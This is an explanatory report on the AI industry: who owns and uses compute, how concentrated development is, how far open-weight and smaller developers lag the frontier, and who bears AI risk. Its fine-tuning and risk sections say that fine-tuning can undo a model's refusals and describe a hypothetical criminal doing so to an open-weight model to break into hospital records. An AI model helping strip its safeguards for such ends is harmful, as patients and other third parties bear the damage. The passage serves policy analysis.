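# Large and small AI developers: who is watched, who is responsible and who bears the risk

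## What kinds of companies develop AI, and what does bearing the risk mean?

Companies of very different sizes develop artificial intelligence (AI). A few of the world's largest corporations own most of the specialised chips that AI runs on, and a handful of laboratories train the strongest models. Other firms train general models that are some months behind, build systems for one trade, or adapt someone else's model. Since 2024 the European Union, California and New York have passed safety laws for the developers of the most advanced models, and whether a developer is covered depends largely on how much computing went into training. Critics fear that this leaves a gap, because a smaller or less famous firm may also build something dangerous. Defenders reply that wider rules would burden newcomers most and so protect the largest companies from competition. Both positions depend on assumptions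 about who builds what, and about what it means for a company to bear a risk.

### How a general model is made

A general-purpose model is a program that can do many kinds of task, such as writing, coding and answering questions. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than rules written by programmers. Training adjusts the weights example by example until the model's outputs come close to what the developers want.

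The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first gather and clean data, then run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model. This pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular use. In fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on a smaller set of material, such as X-ray images, or reward good answers and penalise bad ones. Fine-tuning needs less computing but a lot of human labour. Developers also use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so anyone who can fine-tune the model can try to undo the refusals. Finally, the developer combines the model with other software, such as a chat window, web search and filters that block dangerous requests. ChatGPT, for example,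 is a product built around models such as GPT-5. Different companies may carry out different stages, which is much of the reason it is hard to decide who is responsible.

Running a finished model is called inference. Every answer takes some computing, and newer models that work through a problem in written steps before answering use much more.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. People measure a training run by counting its arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, compares this count to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The European Union's threshold for extra scrutiny is 10^25 operations. People measure hardware by counting chips. Because chips differ in power, the research group Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of operations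 a chip can perform by the number for Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is cheaper. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot by itself surpass the best models, because it requires a stronger model to copy from, but it gives firms capable models they could never have afforded to build from scratch.

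A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let customers send in requests, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. Models released the second way are called open-weight. Small firms and researchers gain a great deal from them, because they can build on work they could not afford to repeat and can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But nobody can recall published weights, because other copies survive even if a hosting site deletes its own. The developer also cannot make users install a fix or stop a determined user from removing the safeguards. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, since their developers do not release the training data and training code.

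### Who does which part of the work

The hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. According to Epoch AI, they mainly use their AI chips to rent out, to supply their own AI laboratories, and to run products such as search and advertising. Amazon does all three and is one of Anthropic's two main suppliers of compute.

Anthropic is a frontier lab, one of the few developers that train the most capable general models. The others usually listed are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI). In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) compiles this composite score from nine evaluations. As of early 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI owned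 more than a small part of the compute it used. Which companies count as frontier labs is a matter of judgement. Sexton's May 2026 list of frontier models also includes entries from the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Follower developers also train general models, but theirs are some months behind the strongest. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, is the clearest current example. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026, when Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the index's nine component tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every other model that Artificial Analysis measured.

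A specialist developer serves one field. The start-up Rime, for example, makes voice systems for call centres. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* describes how Rime's Prism model drafts each reply as text before speaking it, so that the words can be checked against a client's compliance rules. Other developers specialise in biology, computer security or companionship.

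Downstream developers build on a model that someone else trained. They include large companies such as Apple as well as small software firms. Apple's new Siri runs on an Apple model that draws on Google's Gemini technology, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple says Siri doesn't need to beat ChatGPT*. Apple announced the multi-year contract for that technology in January 2026.

Deployers use a finished AI system on customers, staff or the public. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase's security team uses OpenAI's models, through Amazon's cloud, to look for weaknesses in the bank's software. If one of those models damaged a system, it would be a model that OpenAI trained, Amazon hosted and JPMorgan ran.

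Some small firms test AI models. Artificial Analysis measures how able models are and publishes the scores. It now draws 60% of its index from tests with private questions or answers, so that developers cannot train on them. Developers also hire testing firms before a release to look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and the developer decides how much access the testers get.

These categories describe kinds of work, and one company may do several. Google is both a hyperscaler and a frontier lab. It rents compute to its rival Anthropic and supplies the model technology used in an Apple product.

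### Size, visibility and capability

Discussions of "big AI companies" tend to mix up size, visibility and capability, which are better treated separately. Size is a company's money, staff and compute. Visibility is how well known it is and how closely journalists, testers and officials watch it. Capability is what its models can do. Google is high on all three, but other companies can be high on one and lower, sometimes much lower, on another.

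Amazon is large and well known, but in June 2026 Peter DeSantis, the executive in charge of its AI, admitted that its models "haven't been at the frontier" (Stan, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). On 1 December the company released Ergo, an open-weight model, with a comparison that it drew up itself (Amazon, 2026). The figures below are the percentage of tasks each model passed.

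| Model (maker) | DeepSWE (coding) | Terminal-Bench Science (research tasks) | Amazon's private coding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 71.2 | 67.9 | 80.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 71.3 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, previous generation) | 60.1 | 9.0 | 40.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 77.9 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 74.2 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 69.5 | 5.7 | 44.3 |
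| Beam (Reflection) | 42.0 | 1.0 | 26.4 |

On research tasks, the Beijing start-up Moonshot is well ahead of the hyperscaler Amazon, and both are far behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench Science independently and got similar results, with scores of 34 for Moonshot's model, 63 for OpenAI's and 59 for Anthropic's. Amazon's Ergo beats Moonshot's Kimi on the private coding test, but Amazon wrote that test from its own business tasks and has an interest in the result, so the ranking of those two is open to doubt. The wider pattern still deserves attention because Amazon kept the test data out of training. The open-weight models of Moonshot and Amazon score above the leading closed models on DeepSWE, a widely used benchmark, but at least 15 points below them on the private test. How capable a company appears therefore depends a good deal on which test is used.

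Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is a Beijing company that is tiny by the standards of the hyperscalers. It had revenue of RMB 724 million in 2025, roughly US$100 million, and spent more than four times that on research and development, according to filings cited in News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026). In Amazon's comparison, its GLM-5.3 still outscored Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic's previous generation, on both coding tests. It did worse on research tasks, and scored 32 points on the October index, 26 behind the leader.

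A company's size can be measured in more than one way. Z.ai went public in January 2026 at a valuation of about US$6.55 billion, and by October its shares traded at about nine times the offer price. Multiplying the two gives a market value near US$60 billion, for a company with a modest yearly income. Reflection, an American start-up, held talks to raise money at a valuation of US$25 billion and signed billion-dollar deals for computing power, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026). Reflection's model, Beam, is in the bottom row of the table.

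Z.ai also released a widely used model without at first disclosing that it had made it. On 20 August 2026 a free model named Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service through which programmers reach many companies' models. OpenRouter disclosed only that an outside provider had chosen to stay anonymous. Within six days the model had processed about 23 trillion tokens (the fragments into which a model splits text), the biggest launch in the platform's history according to News Anyway. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* reports that outsiders trying to identify the maker compared how the model split up text and handled video, and found answers nearly identical to those of Z.ai's models. One technology site still thought it might be an unreleased Microsoft model, according to *智谱“认领”神秘AI模型Ox Alpha 使用量超DeepSeek一倍* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. On 26 August Z.ai said the model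 was its own and published the weights. Until then, users of one of the most popular models in the world did not know which company to ask about its safety tests.

Moonshot, too, had built its capability before most observers were paying attention. Its release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 surprised the American industry, according to the Associated Press story *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (O'Brien, 2026).

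The distinction matters because legal thresholds based on revenue or compute measure size, and press attention follows visibility. But the harm a model could do depends mainly on its capability, its safeguards and who can access it.

### Three senses of bearing risk

A company can bear a risk by having to prevent the harm, having to pay for it, or suffering it. A company whose systems create a risk may bear it in some of these ways but not others.

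The duty to prevent harm covers testing, safeguards, and decisions about who can use a model. A law may impose it, or a company may take it on voluntarily. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to security customers it has approved, and the model has found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. Smaller firms sometimes restrict access too. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a time because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late October, Artificial Analysis listed the model among those with released weights. Once the weights were released, Z.ai could no longer choose who used the model the way OpenAI can with GPT-6 Cyber.

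Liability is the obligation to pay for harm after it happens. Courts assign it, while contracts and insurance can move it from one party to another. It also encourages prevention, since a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. That reason weakens if the firm is judgment-proof, meaning that its assets are smaller than the damages it could owe. Sexton wants policymakers to make clear that humans ultimately bear responsibility for how they use AI systems. This principle works well enough for a swindler who uses a chatbot to write scam letters, but it helps less when a deployer uses a system as intended and the system fails because of a flaw from its training.

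Exposure means being the one who gets hurt. Those exposed can be a developer's customers, other companies, or people who have never heard of the developer.

The duty to prevent harm, the obligation to pay for it and the exposure to it can fall on different people. In a hypothetical case, a small company publishes the weights of a strong coding model. A criminal downloads a copy, fine-tunes it to stop refusing harmful requests and uses it to break into a hospital's records. The duty to prevent this lay partly with the developer, who could have tested the model in altered form or removed dangerous material from its training data, and partly with the hospital, which could have fixed its software. It is much harder to say who should pay. The criminal may be out of reach, the developer may have little money, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be accountable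 when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful ends. The patients are exposed to the harm, although they had no part in any of these decisions.

If the same developer had kept its weights private, it could have watched for suspicious requests, closed the criminal's account and corrected the model for every user at once. It would still have had the duty, and the ability, to do this after release. With open weights, most of that work passes to whoever runs a copy. That includes downstream developers, who inherit the original model's flaws along with its abilities and have to install any fixes themselves.

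## How concentrated is AI development?

Whoever trains a model has the first responsibility for making it safe, so it matters how many companies train models and how much of the hardware they control. There is no public register of AI chips. The most detailed estimates come from Epoch AI, and how concentrated the industry looks depends a good deal on whether one counts the chips a company owns or the chips it uses.

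### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers, including Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the equivalent of about five million H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together held just over 5%.

The estimates start from chip sales. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, publishes its revenue, and dividing that by the average price gives an approximate number of chips. Estimating how many went to each buyer is harder. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have published estimates for each customer. Epoch AI adjusts those estimates to fit Nvidia's disclosures and the customers' reported spending on buildings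 and equipment. It also counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves as belonging to those companies.

This method leaves out chips smuggled into China and counts chips that buyers have received but not yet switched on. The H100-equivalent is also based on a chip's published specifications, so two fleets with the same total may perform differently. Epoch AI cannot break down a significant minority of the world's chips by owner. The 71% could therefore be off by several points, but five companies would still own well over half.

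### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that specialises in renting out chips, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind's parent company owns more chips than anyone else but gives the laboratory only part of them. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent the whole of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

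Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the compute that five frontier labs used for research, training and inference in December 2025. In the table below, Epoch AI thinks the true figure very probably lies within the 90% range. The last two columns show each lab's middle estimate divided by the five labs' total and by a world total of 16 million.

| Lab | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five | Share of the world |
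|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 3.8% |

The estimate for OpenAI is more reliable than the one for Anthropic. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converts this into chips using the power that each type draws once installed in a server. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, gives a similar figure of 1.64 million. For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Because OpenAI is not a neutral source on its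 rival, Epoch AI allowed for a larger error. It also checked the result against Amazon's campus in Indiana, where about 470,000 H100-equivalents appear to serve Anthropic alone.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates the Google DeepMind figure by multiplying Google's fleet, about 5.0 million H100-equivalents, by a series of shares. It assumes that 69% of the fleet was running and that DeepMind used 46% of the running chips, which gives about 1.6 million. Google has said that around half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI gets the 46% by assuming that DeepMind used 35% of that half and 57% of the rest, but admits that these two shares are largely guesswork. The Meta estimate has the same weakness, because it assumes that Meta's laboratory used about half of the company's running chips and that the rest were used to choose posts and advertisements for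 Facebook and Instagram. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead.

### What the rest of the world's compute does

The five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. If the delay is three months, about 16 million were running, and the labs' 6.1 million made up 38%. If it is six months, about 12 million were running, and the labs' share was roughly half or a little less, because a longer delay also lowers the estimates for Google and Meta. How far the share falls below half depends on the delay, which nobody has measured well.

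Meta and Google use much of the remaining compute to rank content and advertisements. Epoch AI lists other likely users, including developers of language models below the top tier and companies that run open-weight models for customers. Some of the compute goes to models for images, audio, biology and robotics. Follower and specialist developers therefore have a large pool of chips outside the best-known laboratories, though much of it belongs to the same five hyperscalers and is already under long contracts.

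### How the choice of denominator changes the answer

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market with one seller scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with four equal sellers scores 4 × 25² = 2,500. United States agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

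If the five labs are the whole market, the index is:

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200

This is well over the line, and about what four or five equal firms would score. If the market is all the AI compute in the world, the same five firms with the same chips contribute:

10.9² + 9.9² + 7.4² + 6.2² + 3.8² ≈ 325

The labs have about 38% of the world's compute, so measuring against the world total multiplies each lab's share by 0.38 and its square by 0.38², or about a seventh. The full index for world compute would be higher than 325, because it would also include the squared shares of all other users. Nobody knows those shares, but they would add little if the other users are many and small.

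The right denominator depends on the question. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the whole supply chain, argues that a market should end where buyers can no longer substitute one product for another. A bank that wants a model to write software cannot use the chips that rank Instagram posts, so the world total is much too broad for the bank. But the five labs alone are too narrow, since Moonshot, Z.ai and Mistral also sell models that write software. Epoch AI also picked the five because they had the most compute, and a list chosen that way will nearly always look concentrated. The world total is better for asking whether a newcomer could find chips, or whether a government that watched five companies would be watching most of AI.

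Other ways of counting give results between these two. Google owns about 25% of the world's compute, Meta about 10%, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together about 36%. Even if the last three held equal shares, the five hyperscalers would contribute at least 1,150 to an index of compute ownership. For revenue, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI above $40 billion a year and Anthropic at $65 billion in the summer of 2026. It cites an outside estimate of $175 billion for the whole generative AI industry in June, approaching $200 billion by August. Depending on the total used, the two companies would contribute between 1,450 and 1,900 to a revenue index. This probably overstates Anthropic's part, since Anthropic books the full value of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI books only its cut.

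| What is counted | Index |
|---|---|
| Compute used, among the five labs only | about 2,200 |
| Compute used, five labs' contribution to the world index | about 325 |
| Compute owned, five hyperscalers' contribution | at least 1,150 |
| Revenue, OpenAI's and Anthropic's contribution | 1,450–1,900 |
| Use of frontier models (Akimitsu) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud platforms (Akimitsu) | 1,410 |
| Advanced chip packaging (Akimitsu) | 8,100 |
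| Machines that print the most advanced chips (Akimitsu) | 10,000 |

Akimitsu concludes that the public debate focuses on the least concentrated part of the industry. One firm does close to 90% of the packaging for AI chips, and another makes all of the most advanced chip-printing machines. This is a good point about supply, but it is less convincing as reassurance about the developers. Their revenue is more concentrated than the use of their models, which suggests that customers pay much more for the strongest models. Still, a concentration index cannot establish whether the leading firms have market power. Akimitsu repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can also rise because efficient firms win customers.

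### Why development concentrates

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand or a billion people use it. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, or about $19 for each of its roughly one billion users. A rival with ten million users would have to spend about $1,900 per user to match that budget. Inference costs, however, rise with use for firms of any size.

Korinek and Vipra (2025) show that economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent push the market for foundation models, the general models on which others build, towards concentration. Economies of scope are the savings a firm makes when the same inputs serve several products. Akimitsu calls Korinek and Vipra's work the most rigorous economics on the subject. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, draw on that work and the pair's earlier *Market Concentration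 Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) to argue that companies controlling scarce resources at the top of the supply chain can set prices for everyone below, and so have indirect control over the risks there.

User data may add to the advantage of size, because a popular product produces more data, which can improve the next model. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates a market while varying the strength of this feedback, to find the point at which competition among several firms turns into monopoly. The simulation does not measure how strong the feedback is in practice.

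Buildings and chips are expensive too. A one-gigawatt AI data centre needs about $38 billion before it opens, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Most young companies can't pay that, so they rent computing capacity from cloud companies, which have often become their business partners. Until April 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic reportedly passed $360 million to its cloud partners in 2025, about 8% of its revenue. Amazon built the Indiana campus for Anthropic and was its largest shareholder at the time, according to the newsletter ARPU.

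The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, studied such partnerships in 2025. According to Akimitsu, the study examined how they affect access to inputs such as computing power. The worry is what economists call foreclosure, in which a firm that controls an input refuses to supply it to rivals further down the supply chain. Google could in principle do this to Anthropic, since it is both a supplier and a rival. Cen and colleagues raise a different concern, circular financing, in which one company invests in a second, the second in a third, and the third in the first, so that all of them look more valuable than they are.

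To map such ties, Cen and colleagues used a program to extract relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. The search began from 36 large model providers, which is partly why the map is densest around famous firms. It also could not find private deals.

The largest labs have become less dependent on any one partner. OpenAI added Google as a computing supplier in 2025 and Amazon in 2026, and Anthropic added CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. A lab that can commit tens of billions of dollars to renting computing power has some choice of supplier, which a start-up may not have.

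Chips are also scarce, which favours whoever can pay most. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* put hyperscalers' AI spending for the year at nearly $700 billion, which it judged still too little to meet demand. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that a megawatt of compute costs roughly $10–15 million a year and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. A company that earns less per chip has reason to rent its chips to Anthropic instead of using them, as SpaceXAI has partly done.

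### Two labs that grow faster than the world

Epoch AI uses a simple case to show how quickly shares can shift. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share grows by a factor of 4/3 a year. It reaches 27% after one year, 36% after two, 41% after two and a half, and about 84% after five. It would reach 100% about seven months later, so the labs' growth has to slow, or the world's has to speed up, before then.

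The illustration depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's compute recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, a little slower than the example assumes. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If compute grew in step with spending, a lab at OpenAI's pace would take almost five years to double its share of the world total, and one at Anthropic's pace would take about 20 months.

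Patel reached similar results from the two labs' signed contracts, which suggest that they are taking about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40–50% of what is added in 2027. If the world total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, their share would rise from 18% at the end of 2025 to about 25% at the end of 2026 and 37% at the end of 2027, almost the path in Epoch AI's example. To hold a majority by the end of 2028, they would need nearly 60% of that year's new chips. Patel thinks it may be difficult to buy 70–80%, because prices would have to rise to between $25 million and $50 million a megawatt and because Google, Meta and Amazon may not want to sell that much.

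Money also limits how fast the top labs can grow. Hyperscalers' capital spending is heading for $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June, Epoch AI expected this spending to exceed the companies' operating cash flow before the end of the year. If the top labs come to use most of the world's compute, continuing to quadruple their own would require the whole industry's spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

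### What pulls the other way

Open-weight models weaken the link between owning compute and selling a good product. As Patel points out, anyone can rent chips, download Moonshot's Kimi and sell access to it at a profit, without paying for the training. The Chinese developers are also evidence that a small share of the world's compute is enough to stay within months of the leaders. But the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, so they have less income to put towards their next models.

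Investors may make up for some of this. Lenders were willing to back Anthropic before its revenue took off. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for its own infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected to the plan, much of it arranged in early 2026. Having its own data centres would make Anthropic less dependent on its cloud partners. Few other developers could borrow that much.

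Younger companies have raised large sums too. Reflection, which made Beam, raised $2 billion in 2025, and Cognition, which makes software agents that write code, had raised more than $2 billion by September 2026. Such sums let new firms enter, but $2 billion covers only about two weeks of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Spent entirely on compute at 2025 prices, it would rent around 150,000 H100-equivalents for a year, which is more than OpenAI had at the end of 2023 but less than a tenth of what it had two years later. Anthropic signed compute deals worth $517 billion over eleven months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Building on open weights and distillation costs a young company less than trying to keep pace by training its own models.

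## How far behind the leaders are smaller developers?

A dangerous ability that first appears in a model from OpenAI or Anthropic will probably appear in other companies' models later. The lag is the time between the release of the first model from a leading company to reach a given benchmark score and the release of the first model from a follower to reach it. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model to reason in written steps, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1-preview's scores on several benchmarks, on 20 January 2025, so the lag on those benchmarks was about 4.3 months.

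That example comes from *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong. An observer in January 2025 could see that followers had matched a four-month-old model, but nobody in September 2024 could yet measure how long OpenAI's lead would last. Nearly all the figures below are retrospective, so they describe leads that have already closed.

A lag in months also doesn't measure the gap in ability. In June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached that level, according to a calculation in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was at 60. Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones because those are the data available, but open-weight developers are only a rough stand-in for small ones.

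### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI fits a single statistical model to all the scores, which lets it compare AI models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. In the May 2026 edition, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126, and its GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. Scores change a little between editions. OpenAI's o3 scored 144 in the October 2025 edition and 147 in the May 2026 edition.

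Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top places. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record score of 174, against 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 a few days later. In the May edition, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored just under 152, while the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 159.

### Three months, then four

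In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in scores was about 7 points. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

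Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of four months, or 8 points (interval 7 to 11), between 1 January and 28 May. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. To test this, it resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated every score. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples.

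This rule is lenient because a follower's model still passes if it scores lower than the leader's in nine out of ten resamples. When Epoch AI required the follower's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The choice of rule therefore affects the lag more than the change from 2025 to 2026 did, and the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened.

Others have measured the gap differently. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach earlier leading scores. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, which campaigns for open models, uses data from METR, a research nonprofit that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *How far behind are open models* covers 17 benchmarks and measures the time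 between a closed model crossing a score, usually at steps of 5%, and an open model crossing the same score. Dborin's *Prediction* averages over 18 benchmarks.

| Estimate | Yardstick | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Earlier leading scores | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon's Ergo | Earlier leading scores | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Mozilla | Length of task (METR) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
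| Dborin | Average of 18 benchmarks | June 2026 | just under 5 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 9 public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 8 private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |

Researchers disagree about whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that the time open models take to catch an era's first closed model has halved with each era. They needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which opened the current era of software agents. Dborin found that the average gap has stayed flat, and according to *How far behind are open models* it has grown since R1. Three eras are only three data points, and the measured gap depends on which closed model's release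 it is counted from. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Extrapolating any of these trends is risky. By Mozilla's fit, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would close a 4.4-month lag in about eleven months. Dborin predicted in the title of a post that a frontier open-source model would arrive on 3 December 2026, but Raschka put the best open-source model 93 days behind on that date.

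### The lag in cyber ability

For risk, the lag on dangerous abilities matters more than the average lag, and it is best measured for cyberattacks. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on the cyber version of Epoch AI's index, at the level the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a similar comparison based on two kinds of test. In the first, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, the hardest of which require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the second, the models had to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks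 would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network test as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and they contain no active defenders.

The resulting lag of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also rated GLM-5.2 equal to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability, and equal to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability. But AISI warned that its result did not predict whether followers would repeat the large jump made in April by two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

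GLM-5.3, which followed GLM-5.2 by two months, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, just above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, it scored 54.4% against Mythos 5's 78.0%, as eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports. One could call the lag zero on the first test and large on the second. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The later measurements of the lag are six months or less.

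### Why followers catch up

Smaller developers have far less money and compute than the leaders, and many specialists expected them to fall further behind. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who has long argued for open models, writes that smaller developers have stayed much closer than expected.

Each new generation of chips performs more operations per dollar, so a training run of a given size costs less every year. A developer that repeats a leader's run a year later pays less for it, provided it can get the chips.

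Training methods also improve, so that the same ability needs fewer operations. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's May 2026 table pairs estimates of training compute with ECI scores:

| Model (maker) | Release | Training compute (10^24 operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
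| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

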